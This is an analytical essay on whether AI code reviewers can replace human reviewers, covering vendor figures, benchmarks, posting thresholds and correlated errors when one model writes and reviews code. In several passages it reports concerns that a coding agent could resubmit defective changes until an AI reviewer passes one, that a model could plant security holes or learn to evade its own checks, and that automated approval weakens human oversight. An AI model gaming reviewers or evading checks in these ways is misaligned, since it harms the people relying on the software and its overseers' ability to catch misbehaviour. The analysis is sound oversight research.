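The Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that checking agents' code, once thought easier than producing it, is now harder. Tests and AI judges measure only a stand-in for what somebody wanted, and people often can't say what they wanted until they see a result that is wrong. The team, which develops the Qwen language models, built an AI judge to screen coding tasks made from real pull requests. Some requests relied on private Slack conversations, and some tests required output containing a typo. The judge scored 91 to 95 out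 of 100 at telling whether a request was clear, but only 75 to 81 at telling whether the tests matched the request (the score combines precision and recall). It did best on the second task when it could see the developers' own fix, which a reviewer of a new change doesn't have.

The Qwen Team also worries that a model in training learns to exploit weak checks. Something similar could happen without training if a coding agent keeps revising a change until the AI reviewer passes it. If the reviewer misses a particular defect one time in ten and each review is independent, an agent that submits five versions containing the defect has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through.

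*Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a reply to Monperrus from a developer who runs several AI reviewers, objects mainly that agents may have no specification to check against. The developer agrees that people can't keep up and should stop inspecting code line by line, but argues that somebody has to decide what "correct" means before agents can check for it. Monperrus treats this as an exception, while the developer considers it central to every non-trivial change. The developer's evidence is that AI reviewers caught factual errors in two blog posts, but a person had to work out what the posts should have said. This tells us little about how often software changes lack a specification. Some requirements that seem unwritten are also recorded somewhere, which is why Clinton recommends giving agents access to chat threads and past reviews.

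The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Monperrus also expects developers to spend more of their time specifying what they want. Both would take people out of the approval queue. But if a person has to settle the requirements for each change, changes may instead wait to be specified. A team that has 10 hours a day for this work and spends 15 minutes on each specification can specify 40 changes a day, however fast its agents write and review them.

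### Exceptions that depend on the agents

Critics might say that only a person can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that reviewers of single changes rarely judge this anyway, and that teams should rely on design documents and separate architecture reviews. The comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted support his claim about reviewers. But a design can decay through hundreds of changes that are each too small for an architecture review, and under his proposal perhaps no person would read any of them. Human review doesn't reliably prevent this either. *party of one for code review*, from Kent Beck's newsletter, describes structural problems that nobody noticed until the team had built three more features on top of them.

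Monperrus accepts that laws and company rules assume a named human decision-maker, and that automated approval leaves a gap in responsibility when a change causes harm. He would move ethical questions to requirements writing and to monitoring after release. Companies would govern AI reviewers as they govern other automated checks, and people would review changes that agents flag as uncertain or high-risk.

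That last step depends on the agent noticing the problem, and Monperrus himself says that agents can't reliably notice when a change to data collection violates customers' reasonable expectations of privacy. If the agent misses the problem, it won't flag the change, and no person will look at it. A company could instead require human approval for any change to certain files, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it would have to know in advance which files are dangerous.

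### Why AI developers care about review speed

For AI developers, the code waiting for review includes the code that builds their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Once Claude's code is as good as people's, Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, human review will limit the pace of AI development.

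The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

If writing code took 60% of the time on a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

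Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer, says human review has already become a bottleneck at the company, but it gives no figures for how long changes wait. It also discusses how progress could be limited by computing power and by people's ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

Anthropic has been moving towards Monperrus's position. When it launched its reviewer in March, it left approval to people (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026). By July, AI alone was reviewing some changes to the outer layers of the product, while people still approved changes to its core, according to Cat Wu of the Claude Code team in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026).

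OpenAI's researchers emphasise control more than speed. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz argues that people will lose reliable control unless their ability to verify code grows as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model could introduce a security hole by accident or on purpose, and they present their reviewer as a way to support human judgement.

When an AI reviewer approves code instead of a person, that person loses a chance to notice that a model is misbehaving. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which models behave in ways their developers didn't intend, could compound as models build their successors. It also says that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, though it doubts that one company stopping alone would achieve much. If Anthropic is right that slowing down would be good,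 some of the delay that human review adds to building AI may be worth keeping.

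## How an AI reviewer works, and what its makers report

OpenAI described the code reviewer inside Codex in December 2025, and Anthropic released Code Review, part of Claude Code, in March 2026. Each company sells its tool and runs it on all or nearly all of its own pull requests. OpenAI trained one model specifically for reviewing, while Anthropic uses a group of agents to review each change.

### From a new pull request to a posted comment

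Suppose the developer at the online shop submits a change that lets customers pay partly with vouchers. If the shop uses Anthropic's tool, opening the pull request can start a review automatically. The shop can also have it review the change again whenever the author uploads more edits, or only when somebody asks.

The tool first has to gather context, because the changed lines rarely contain everything a reviewer needs. A reviewer might miss a mistake in the voucher code without also reading the refund code. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier AI reviewers received just the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which made them fast but unable to take the rest of the program into account. When the OpenAI team let GPT-5 read the whole repository (all of the project's code) and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. *(When)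 Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested review agents on bugs that people had verified, likewise advises companies to supply knowledge about the repository, especially if it is large and private.

An AI reviewer may also need to see more than one repository. In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers changed Claude Code so that it would delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it keep deleting the reasoning at every later step, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests. The company later ran Code Review on the same pull requests and supplied the other repositories needed to understand them. The tool found the bug when it used the Opus 4.7 model, but not when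 it used the older Opus 4.6. This is a single bug, and by then the engineers knew which repositories mattered. Still, Anthropic thought the missing context important enough to start adding support for extra repositories.

Some context isn't in any repository. Trębacz notes in her talk that the reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. A team can reduce the guessing by writing instructions. Anthropic's agents read a file called REVIEW.md, where the shop could state that the free delivery minimum applies to the order total before vouchers.

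The AI reviewer then searches for defects. Anthropic's agents work in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or features that used to work and no longer do. Large changes get more agents. GitHub's Copilot has several AI reviewers read the same change independently, because even separate runs of one model can find different bugs (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026).

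A search this broad produces false alarms, so a second pass tries to remove them. Anthropic's tool checks each suspected problem against what the code does. In an example from GitHub, one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The agent that checks the findings had reason to drop the warning, because it could open a file outside the change where the app already handled missing products.

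Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, filters by voting instead. Four reviewers read the change, and the tool posts a problem only if enough of them report it. Suppose the threshold is two and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle defect, at least one of them will spot it 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but two or more will do so only 35% of the time. If each has a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, the vote cuts the chance of posting it from 19% to 1.4%. In this example, voting filters out over 90% of false alarms, but also over half of the subtle defects that at least one reviewer found. An obvious defect that each reviewer spots 90% of the time would almost always be posted.

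Finally, the tool merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them. Anthropic's documentation describes three labels, for important problems, minor ones ("nits") and bugs that were in the code before the change. Comments appear beside the lines they concern, with a summary on top, after about 20 minutes on average. The tool doesn't approve or block changes, but it publishes a count of its findings in a form that other programs can read, so a company could set its own server to refuse any change with an important problem.

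### When a comment is worth posting

After the second pass, the tool may still hold findings that are probably wrong but might be right. OpenAI wants its reviewer to post a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a comment as:

Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment prevents the harm the defect would have done. A person has to check every comment, right or wrong, so the effort of checking counts in full however likely the comment is to be right. A false alarm may also lead the programmer to "fix" sound code or read the next comment less carefully.

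OpenAI doesn't publish values for these costs, so the ones here are invented. Say that a defect in the voucher change would cost the shop £300, that checking a comment takes £20 of a developer's time, and that a false alarm does another £30 of damage. The reviewer has two findings:

- It is 90% sure that the mobile app will reject every voucher. The comment is worth 0.9 × £300 − £20 − 0.1 × £30 = £247, so the tool should post it.
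- It is 10% sure that two people who redeem a single-use voucher at the same moment would both get the discount. That comment is worth 0.1 × £300 − £20 − 0.9 × £30 = −£17, so the tool should leave it out.

Setting the value to zero and solving for P(correct) gives the confidence at which a comment starts to be worth posting:

P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

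With these costs, the threshold is 50/330, or about 15%. If a tool has ten findings that are each 10% likely to be right, on average one of them is a real defect. Posting all ten would lose the team £170, so a tool that follows the rule posts none. It has in some sense found the real defect, but its makers have reasonably decided that it shouldn't report findings this unlikely to be right.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If the doubtful finding concerned stored card details and the harm were £10,000, it would drop to 0.5%. If the finding took longer to check, the threshold would rise. Trębacz says she several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned it was right only after an hour of investigating. At £80 for that hour, the threshold for a £300 defect is 33%. Subtle defects tend to take the longest to confirm, so the rule tends to set the highest thresholds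 for the defects a reader would be least likely to notice alone.

The threshold also depends on whether anyone reads the change after the AI does. If a colleague will read it and would catch 30% of such defects, a correct comment saves only £210 on average, and the threshold rises from 15% to 21%. If nobody else will read it, the comment saves the full £300. A company should therefore want an AI reviewer that can approve changes to raise more doubtful findings than one that only comments.

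Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted somewhat lower recall in OpenAI's reviewer in exchange for comments that developers would trust, because people stop using a noisy tool. For the automatic checks that OpenAI uses when training its coding models, they prefer higher recall even if it brings more false alarms, since no person has to read them. Instructions can also shift the balance, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to listing everything the model can find. The team found that extra computation mostly made the reviewer better at judging how likely its findings were to be right, and the choice of which findings to report depends on that judgment.

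### What a wider search costs

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between recall and false alarms. The team traced the faulty lines behind each bug in SWE-bench back to the pull request that introduced them, then used a language model to discard bugs that a reviewer couldn't reasonably have noticed. This left 584 pull requests, or 174 in a smaller set that the team checked by hand. The agent sees the original change but no bug report.

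The team ran two kinds of agent on the 174 changes. One read the change once and wrote its comments. The other then went over its own review again, with instructions to look for bugs it had missed. A different model judged whether each comment identified the known bug, made some other valid suggestion or was noise, meaning wrong or trivial. With GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Measure | One reading | Repeated search |
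|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found (recall) | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Comments that identified the known bug | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Comments that were useful in any way | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| Useful comments for each noisy one | 5.11 | 1.95 |

The percentages imply that the repeated search found 57 of the bugs instead of 47 and wrote about 380 noisy comments instead of 220, or about 16 extra noisy comments for each extra bug. At the invented cost of £50 per noisy comment, each extra bug would cost about £800 to find. That would be too much for a mistake in a delivery charge but well worth paying for a leak of card details. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the repeated search wrote more noisy comments than useful ones.

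Pereira and colleagues call the second row of the table precision, but it greatly underestimates the share of reported problems that were real. They know of only one bug in each change, so a comment about a second real bug counts as a mistake. The third row overestimates that share because it includes suggestions about style. Neither agent had free access to the whole repository, and OpenAI had found that such access improves both recall and precision.

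Newer models haven't removed the trade-off. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), Claude Code found 23–29% of the listed problems when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, but only 7–8% of its comments matched a listed problem. With the later Claude Opus 4.8, it found fewer of the problems (13%), but more of its comments matched one (16%). The later model was more selective, which is better or worse depending on what a company wants.

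One way to state the preference is the Fβ score, which GitHub uses in its own benchmark, ReviewBench:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

At β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β gives recall more weight. With a recall of 26% and a precision of 7.5%, near the middle of their ranges, the noisier Claude Code settings score 0.12 at β = 1, below the more selective Opus 4.8 at 0.14. At β = 2 the noisier settings score higher, with 0.17 against 0.14. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that users can set β and that the ranking of tools changes with it. The ranking at a high β is the relevant one for a company that wants a tool to approve changes.

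### Whose bugs the benchmark contains

The bugs in CR-Bench had already been merged into well-known open-source projects, presumably after a person had reviewed the code, so the 27–33% is recall on bugs that people had missed. An AI reviewer that catches a quarter or more of those would be a valuable addition to a human reviewer.

Whether an AI reviewer could replace a human one depends on whether it catches the problems that people catch. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) introduced c-CRAB, a test built from problems that human reviewers had raised on real pull requests. Review agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review, caught only about 40% of them. Some of these problems may concern house standards rather than defects, and the test dates from March 2026, several models ago. But it comes closest to showing what a company would lose without human reviewers, which at that time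 was more than half of the problems they would have pointed out.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026), a November study of pull requests that AI tools had reviewed, reports precision of about 60% and recall of about 41%. In 84% of the pull requests, nobody besides the author commented after the tool did. Among pull requests with at least two human reviewers, recall fell to 37% and precision to 55%. Recall may be lower there because more reviewers find more of the problems that the tool missed. If so, recall figures from changes that few people read are too high.

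### The makers' own figures

The companies that make AI reviewers have far more data than any benchmark. All of the figures below are self-reported.

| Maker and date | Model | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | The same | Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive |
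| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude (version not given) | The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude (version not given) | Engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude (version not given) | A review costs $15–25 on average |
| GitHub, December 2026 | Several models, depending on the tier | The tool catches an estimated 57% (Lite), 61% (Balanced) or 67% (Max) of issues |

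OpenAI's 52.7% is a fair sign that developers find the comments useful (the share was a little lower for code that Codex had written). It doesn't exactly measure precision, since an author may put off fixing a real problem, or may change sound code because that is quicker than disputing the comment. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge comments directly, but Trębacz says they struggled to tell whether comments were right on code they hadn't written, which is a good reason to track what authors do instead.

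Anthropic reports that the share of changes getting substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool's own comments count toward that share, so a tool that commented on every change would raise it to 100%, whether or not the comments were right. Anthropic's figures on findings by change size are more informative. Changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5 findings, and changes of over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5. That is at least one finding per 100 lines in the small changes and at most 0.75 in the large ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the tool may miss more in them.

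The figure of under 1% leaves out false alarms that engineers ignore, so it almost certainly doesn't mean a precision of 99%. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code*, a spokesperson said that "marked incorrect" meant an engineer had actively closed the comment without fixing the problem. If 20 findings in 100 were wrong and engineers closed one in 25 of those, the rate would be 0.8%. VentureBeat adds that Anthropic hadn't compared the tool's findings with a list of defects established by expert reviewers. For comparison, GitHub says that 75% of comments from Balanced, its most precise tier, pointed to real issues.

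GitHub is unusual in estimating recall. ReviewBench, which it uses for development, has 219 pull requests and a list of known problems drawn from human reviewers, later corrections, analysis programs and AI models. For live use, where no such list exists, GitHub measures recall by how much more human review a change needs. If the estimates for the three tiers rest on that measure, they leave out defects that both the tool and people missed, and true recall is lower. GitHub also tested the tiers on different code. The Max test covered 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, while the Lite and Balanced tests covered 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the two companies.

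The last few defects seem expensive to find. The median review cost $0.19 with Lite, $1.18 with Balanced and $7.90 with Max. Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and raises estimated recall by ten percentage points. Anthropic's documentation still gives a price of $15–25 per review for its own tool. At $20 a review, a team that submits 16 changes a day and has each reviewed once would pay $320 a day. A team that has the tool review every new upload pays for several reviews of one change. The company's spokesperson told VentureBeat that buyers should think of the tool as insurance against a failure in production.

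By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was reporting results for its whole review process rather than for the tool alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks and AI review, with human approval depending on risk. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) relays the figures: between June and September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. If the changes were exactly double and 40%, the team reversed 20% more pull requests in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Better coding models could explain some of the lower rate, since they make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch.

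### How fast the models are improving

Anthropic has also tested how well successive Claude models find 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. The models received the code from before each fix, and a bug counted as found only if the model produced an input that made the program misbehave. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs by reviewing the code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

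Some of that improvement may come from models recalling bugs that were already public. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten that had been public by the end of 2024. No model recalled anything about nine of the 21 bugs. Opus 4.5 found one of those nine and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the improvement seems real, but its size is very uncertain with so few bugs. The task was easier than code review in that the models had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, but harder in that they had to search a whole program rather than one change.

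Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule that the code was supposed to follow, up from 11 without the rule. This strongly supports the view that missing specifications often hold back reviewers, whether human or AI. It also means that a company could raise its tool's recall by writing down what its code should do, without waiting for a better model.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

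*When AI builds itself* reports Anthropic's analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic concluded that its AI reviewer would have caught "roughly a third" of those bugs before they reached production if it had reviewed every change.

This figure measures the tool's recall only on bugs that had already escaped the company's other checks, not on defects in general. If tests and human reviewers stop 80 of 100 defects, the other 20 reach users and cause incidents, and the AI reviewer would have caught about seven of those. The sample doesn't show how many of the 80 it would have caught, so its overall recall could be anywhere from 7%, if it would have caught none of them, to 87%, if it would have caught them all.

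Neither extreme is likely. The escaped defects are probably harder to catch than average, since everybody missed them, which suggests that the tool catches more than a third of the rest. But c-CRAB found that AI reviewers missed most of the problems people had raised, so a company can't assume that the tool catches what its people already catch.

Catching a third of the escaped bugs is a large gain for a company that adds an AI reviewer and keeps all its existing checks. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the other 80 would get through if the company removed its human reviewers.

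There are also practical reasons to doubt the one-third figure. Anthropic doesn't give the number of bugs, the model, or how many false alarms the tool raised on the same changes. The false alarms matter because a reviewer set to report everything would do well in this kind of test. A comment also prevents an incident only if the change's author believes it and acts on it, which is less certain when the author is busy and has several other comments to read.

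### What a clean review is worth

A clean review is the result that matters most for the queue, since it is the one on which an AI reviewer would approve a change. Its value depends on recall. Suppose that 10% of a team's changes contain a defect, that the AI reviewer flags a third of those, and that it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Flagged | Clean review | Total |
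|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Sound changes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Of the 922 changes with a clean review, 67 are defective, so a clean review lowers the chance of a defect only from 10% to about 7%. A flag is much more informative, since 33 of the 78 flagged changes are defective, which raises the chance from 10% to 42%.

In general, if d is the share of changes with a defect, r the tool's recall and f the share of sound changes it flags, the chance that a change with a clean review is defective is:

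d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

Lowering the false alarm rate, f, would barely reduce the share of defective changes among those with a clean review. Even with no false alarms, that share would stay at about 7%, because nearly all sound changes already get a clean review. Only higher recall would reduce it much. At a recall of two thirds, about what GitHub estimates for Max, the share would be 3.8%. To bring it below 1%, the tool would need to catch over 91% of defective changes. A tool tuned for commenting, with high precision and modest recall, is therefore poorly suited to approving changes.

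Better coding agents would also help. If only 1% of changes were defective before review, 0.7% of those that got a clean review from the same tool would still be defective. Most of the safety would then come from the coding agent rather than the review.

Real teams might see a higher share than the illustration's 7%. The blogger paddo had a second model review 51 changes that Claude had passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 (57%). He may well have sought a second opinion mainly on his riskiest changes, so that share is unlikely to hold for changes in general. But it is so much higher than 7% that a company has good reason to measure the share on its own code before trusting anyone's average.

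A review can also produce no findings because the tool didn't check. By default, Anthropic's tool concentrates on bugs that would break the product and ignores missing tests. A team can set it to skip certain files. If a review fails, runs out of time or would exceed the monthly budget, the tool posts a notice, and the developers can still merge the change. A company that let its server merge any change with no important findings would have to make sure a review had taken place.

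Whether a human review is worth its cost depends on the defects that remain after a clean AI review. The earlier estimate, that a £30 human review breaks even when a defect costs £10,000, assumed that one change in 100 still had a serious defect. If 7% are still defective and a colleague has the same 30% chance of catching the defect, the break-even cost falls to about £1,400. Many defects cost less than that, but a shop that charges the wrong price for a weekend could easily lose more. The 30% may be too high, because a colleague might overlook the same defects that the AI reviewer did.

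## When author and reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose the online shop wants its £50 minimum for free delivery to apply to the total before vouchers, but nobody has written this down. A coding agent assumes the minimum applies after vouchers and writes the code that way. If the AI reviewer makes the same assumption, it won't flag the mistake.

A second check helps only when it catches something the first check missed. Two checkers have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent checkers would. An author and a reviewer can have correlated errors, and so can two reviewers.

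### How much a second reviewer adds

Take two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, so both miss 4% of all defects. If their errors are correlated, both miss more than that. With m for the share of defects that each reviewer misses and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

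A ρ of 0 means that the errors are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that both reviewers always miss the same defects.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Defects both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the second reviewer's recall multiplied by (1 − ρ). If the correlation ρ is 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of defects when tested alone catches only 40% of the defects that get past the first reviewer.

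This also applies to a person who reads a change after an AI reviewer has passed it. If she catches 30% of all defects, the AI reviewer catches a third, and their errors have a correlation of 0.21, she will catch only about 23% of the defects that the AI reviewer missed. (The formula for unequal reviewers replaces m² with the product of their miss rates, and m(1 − m) with the geometric mean of the two values.)

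Reviewers' errors can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose every reviewer misses 5% of the easy defects and 35% of the hard ones, and half the defects are hard. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Two such reviewers both miss 6.25% of the defects, a correlation of 0.14, even if they work independently on each defect. Choosing a different second reviewer won't reduce this correlation unless the new reviewer finds different defects hard.

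A company might hope to overcome correlation by adding more reviewers. A standard formula from statistics gives the effective number of reviewers when n of them have an average error correlation of ρ:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of reviewers comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n, but if each pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the result is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.21 therefore count as 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones. At 0.5 they count as 1.8. However many reviewers the company adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 4.8 for a correlation of 0.21 and 2 for 0.5.

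The effective number doesn't determine how often all the reviewers miss a defect. If 3.5 independent reviewers each missed 20% of defects, they would all miss about 0.4%. But suppose ten reviewers with the same miss rate always agree on 21% of defects and judge the rest independently. Their correlation is still 0.21, yet all ten miss about 4.2% of defects (0.21 × 0.2), more than ten times as many. Adding an eleventh reviewer of the same kind would hardly lower that rate.

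### Shared errors in exams, chat and medicine

The largest studies of correlated errors in language models concern tasks other than code, so they only suggest what happens in code review.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. Across 71 models and a second set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

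This measure applies when the author and reviewer both misunderstand a change. If they misunderstand it in different ways, the code won't do what the reviewer expects, and the reviewer may at least question it. If they misunderstand it in the same way, the code will look right to the reviewer. But the measure doesn't count how often two models get the same question wrong, so it can't provide the value of ρ in the formulas above.

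Kim and colleagues also found that two models from the same company matched each other's wrong answers more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the second set, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched a typical model's wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often. Models marking other models' work tended to overrate weaker ones, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

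In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation directly by having AI judges choose the better of two chatbot replies and comparing the choices with trusted answers. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five small models that anyone can download, each with two styles of prompt. The average error correlation was 0.21, which gives the figure of 3.5 independent reviewers.

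Three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did.

Strong models can be the better checkers despite this. If two strong models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases. Two of the small models, each wrong about 34% of the time, would both be wrong on 11.6% of cases even if their errors were independent. The high correlation still matters, because a company that assumed the strong models' errors were independent would expect a second one to cut errors from 8% to 0.6%, when it cuts them only to 4.8%.

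Even a checker with a very different design can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares how essays, chatbot replies and other work were graded by language models and by Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. When Jev was confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense. Jev and the language models mostly gave lower marks than the human graders did, perhaps because the graders followed conventions that weren't in the instructions. An unwritten rule about vouchers could mislead two code reviewers in the same way.

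A model might also judge its own work by a different standard from the one it used to produce it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this on ten models and 491 concepts. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, such as a question whose correct answer is "none of the above", and then asked the same model whether the result had that property. Some models were much more consistent than others.

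In a set of medical cases, models that applied the same understanding more consistently when giving advice and when checking it reproduced more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed. If a model is consistently wrong about a disease, the same error will affect both its advice and its check of that advice. This is an association across ten models in one field and may not hold for code, but it is a reason not to treat a coding agent's approval of its own change as evidence that the change is right.

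### Shared errors in programs

Two studies from 2026 measured shared errors in writing code, not in reviewing it. A reviewer that would have written the same faulty line seems more likely to accept it, but neither study tested this.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models, many of them small or fairly old, wrote for 224 contest problems. The researchers removed programs that failed three basic tests and ran more tests on the rest. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they should share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 / 30). On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

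On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%. This is a bad sign for review, because an order of exactly £50 is also an edge case. Some of the overlap may occur because some tests are harder than others. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Knight and Leveson had asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran each of the 48 programs that passed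 a 200-case entry test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent.

Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Several conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. The faulty programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much bigger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8, when they do.

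Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. When two programs from different agents both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs 55% of the time. The figure was 65% when both programs came from the same agent, so switching agents made only a modest difference. Codex was the only agent whose programs, after passing the entry test, did not fail on any of the million inputs.

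The 1986 result also shows that people make correlated errors, so a human reviewer isn't a fully independent check. But a company that replaces a human reviewer with an AI one still loses a check that probably fails on different cases from a language model, as the c-CRAB results suggest.

### When one model writes and reviews

OpenAI has the most direct evidence on a model reviewing its own code, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

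The 36% shows that the model doesn't automatically approve its own work. But OpenAI doesn't give the matching figure for human-written pull requests, so we can't tell whether the reviewer is more lenient with Codex's code. The gap between 46% and 53% is also weak evidence either way. Both figures describe only comments that the reviewer wrote, so they leave out any mistake that both author and reviewer missed. The lower figure could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, that developers cared less about code they hadn't written themselves, or that Codex got different kinds of task.

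OpenAI's test of recall addresses the question more directly. At every computing budget, the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human code than in Codex's code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. This could be because the model has trouble seeing its own kind of mistake, or because the coding agent had already removed its obvious mistakes and left only the difficult ones.

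Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on both kinds of code and that oversight hasn't meaningfully weakened. They add that no clean, direct measurement exists and that the two sets of pull requests may differ. They are also watching for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks.

The conclusion is reasonable for the problems tested, but an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found all of them, so the test set leaves out the defects that reviewer missed, which matter most here. Suppose Codex's code has 100 defects, the earlier reviewer found 60, and the new one finds 54 of those 60. The new reviewer's measured recall is 90%, but if it also misses the other 40, its true recall is 54%. A fairer test would use defects found without an AI reviewer's help, for example through customer complaints.

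### Another developer's model

The obvious remedy is to have a different company's model do the review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), using Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for the same 116 contest problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but couldn't run anything, and had to return a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests and how many programs the review fixed or broke.

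| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

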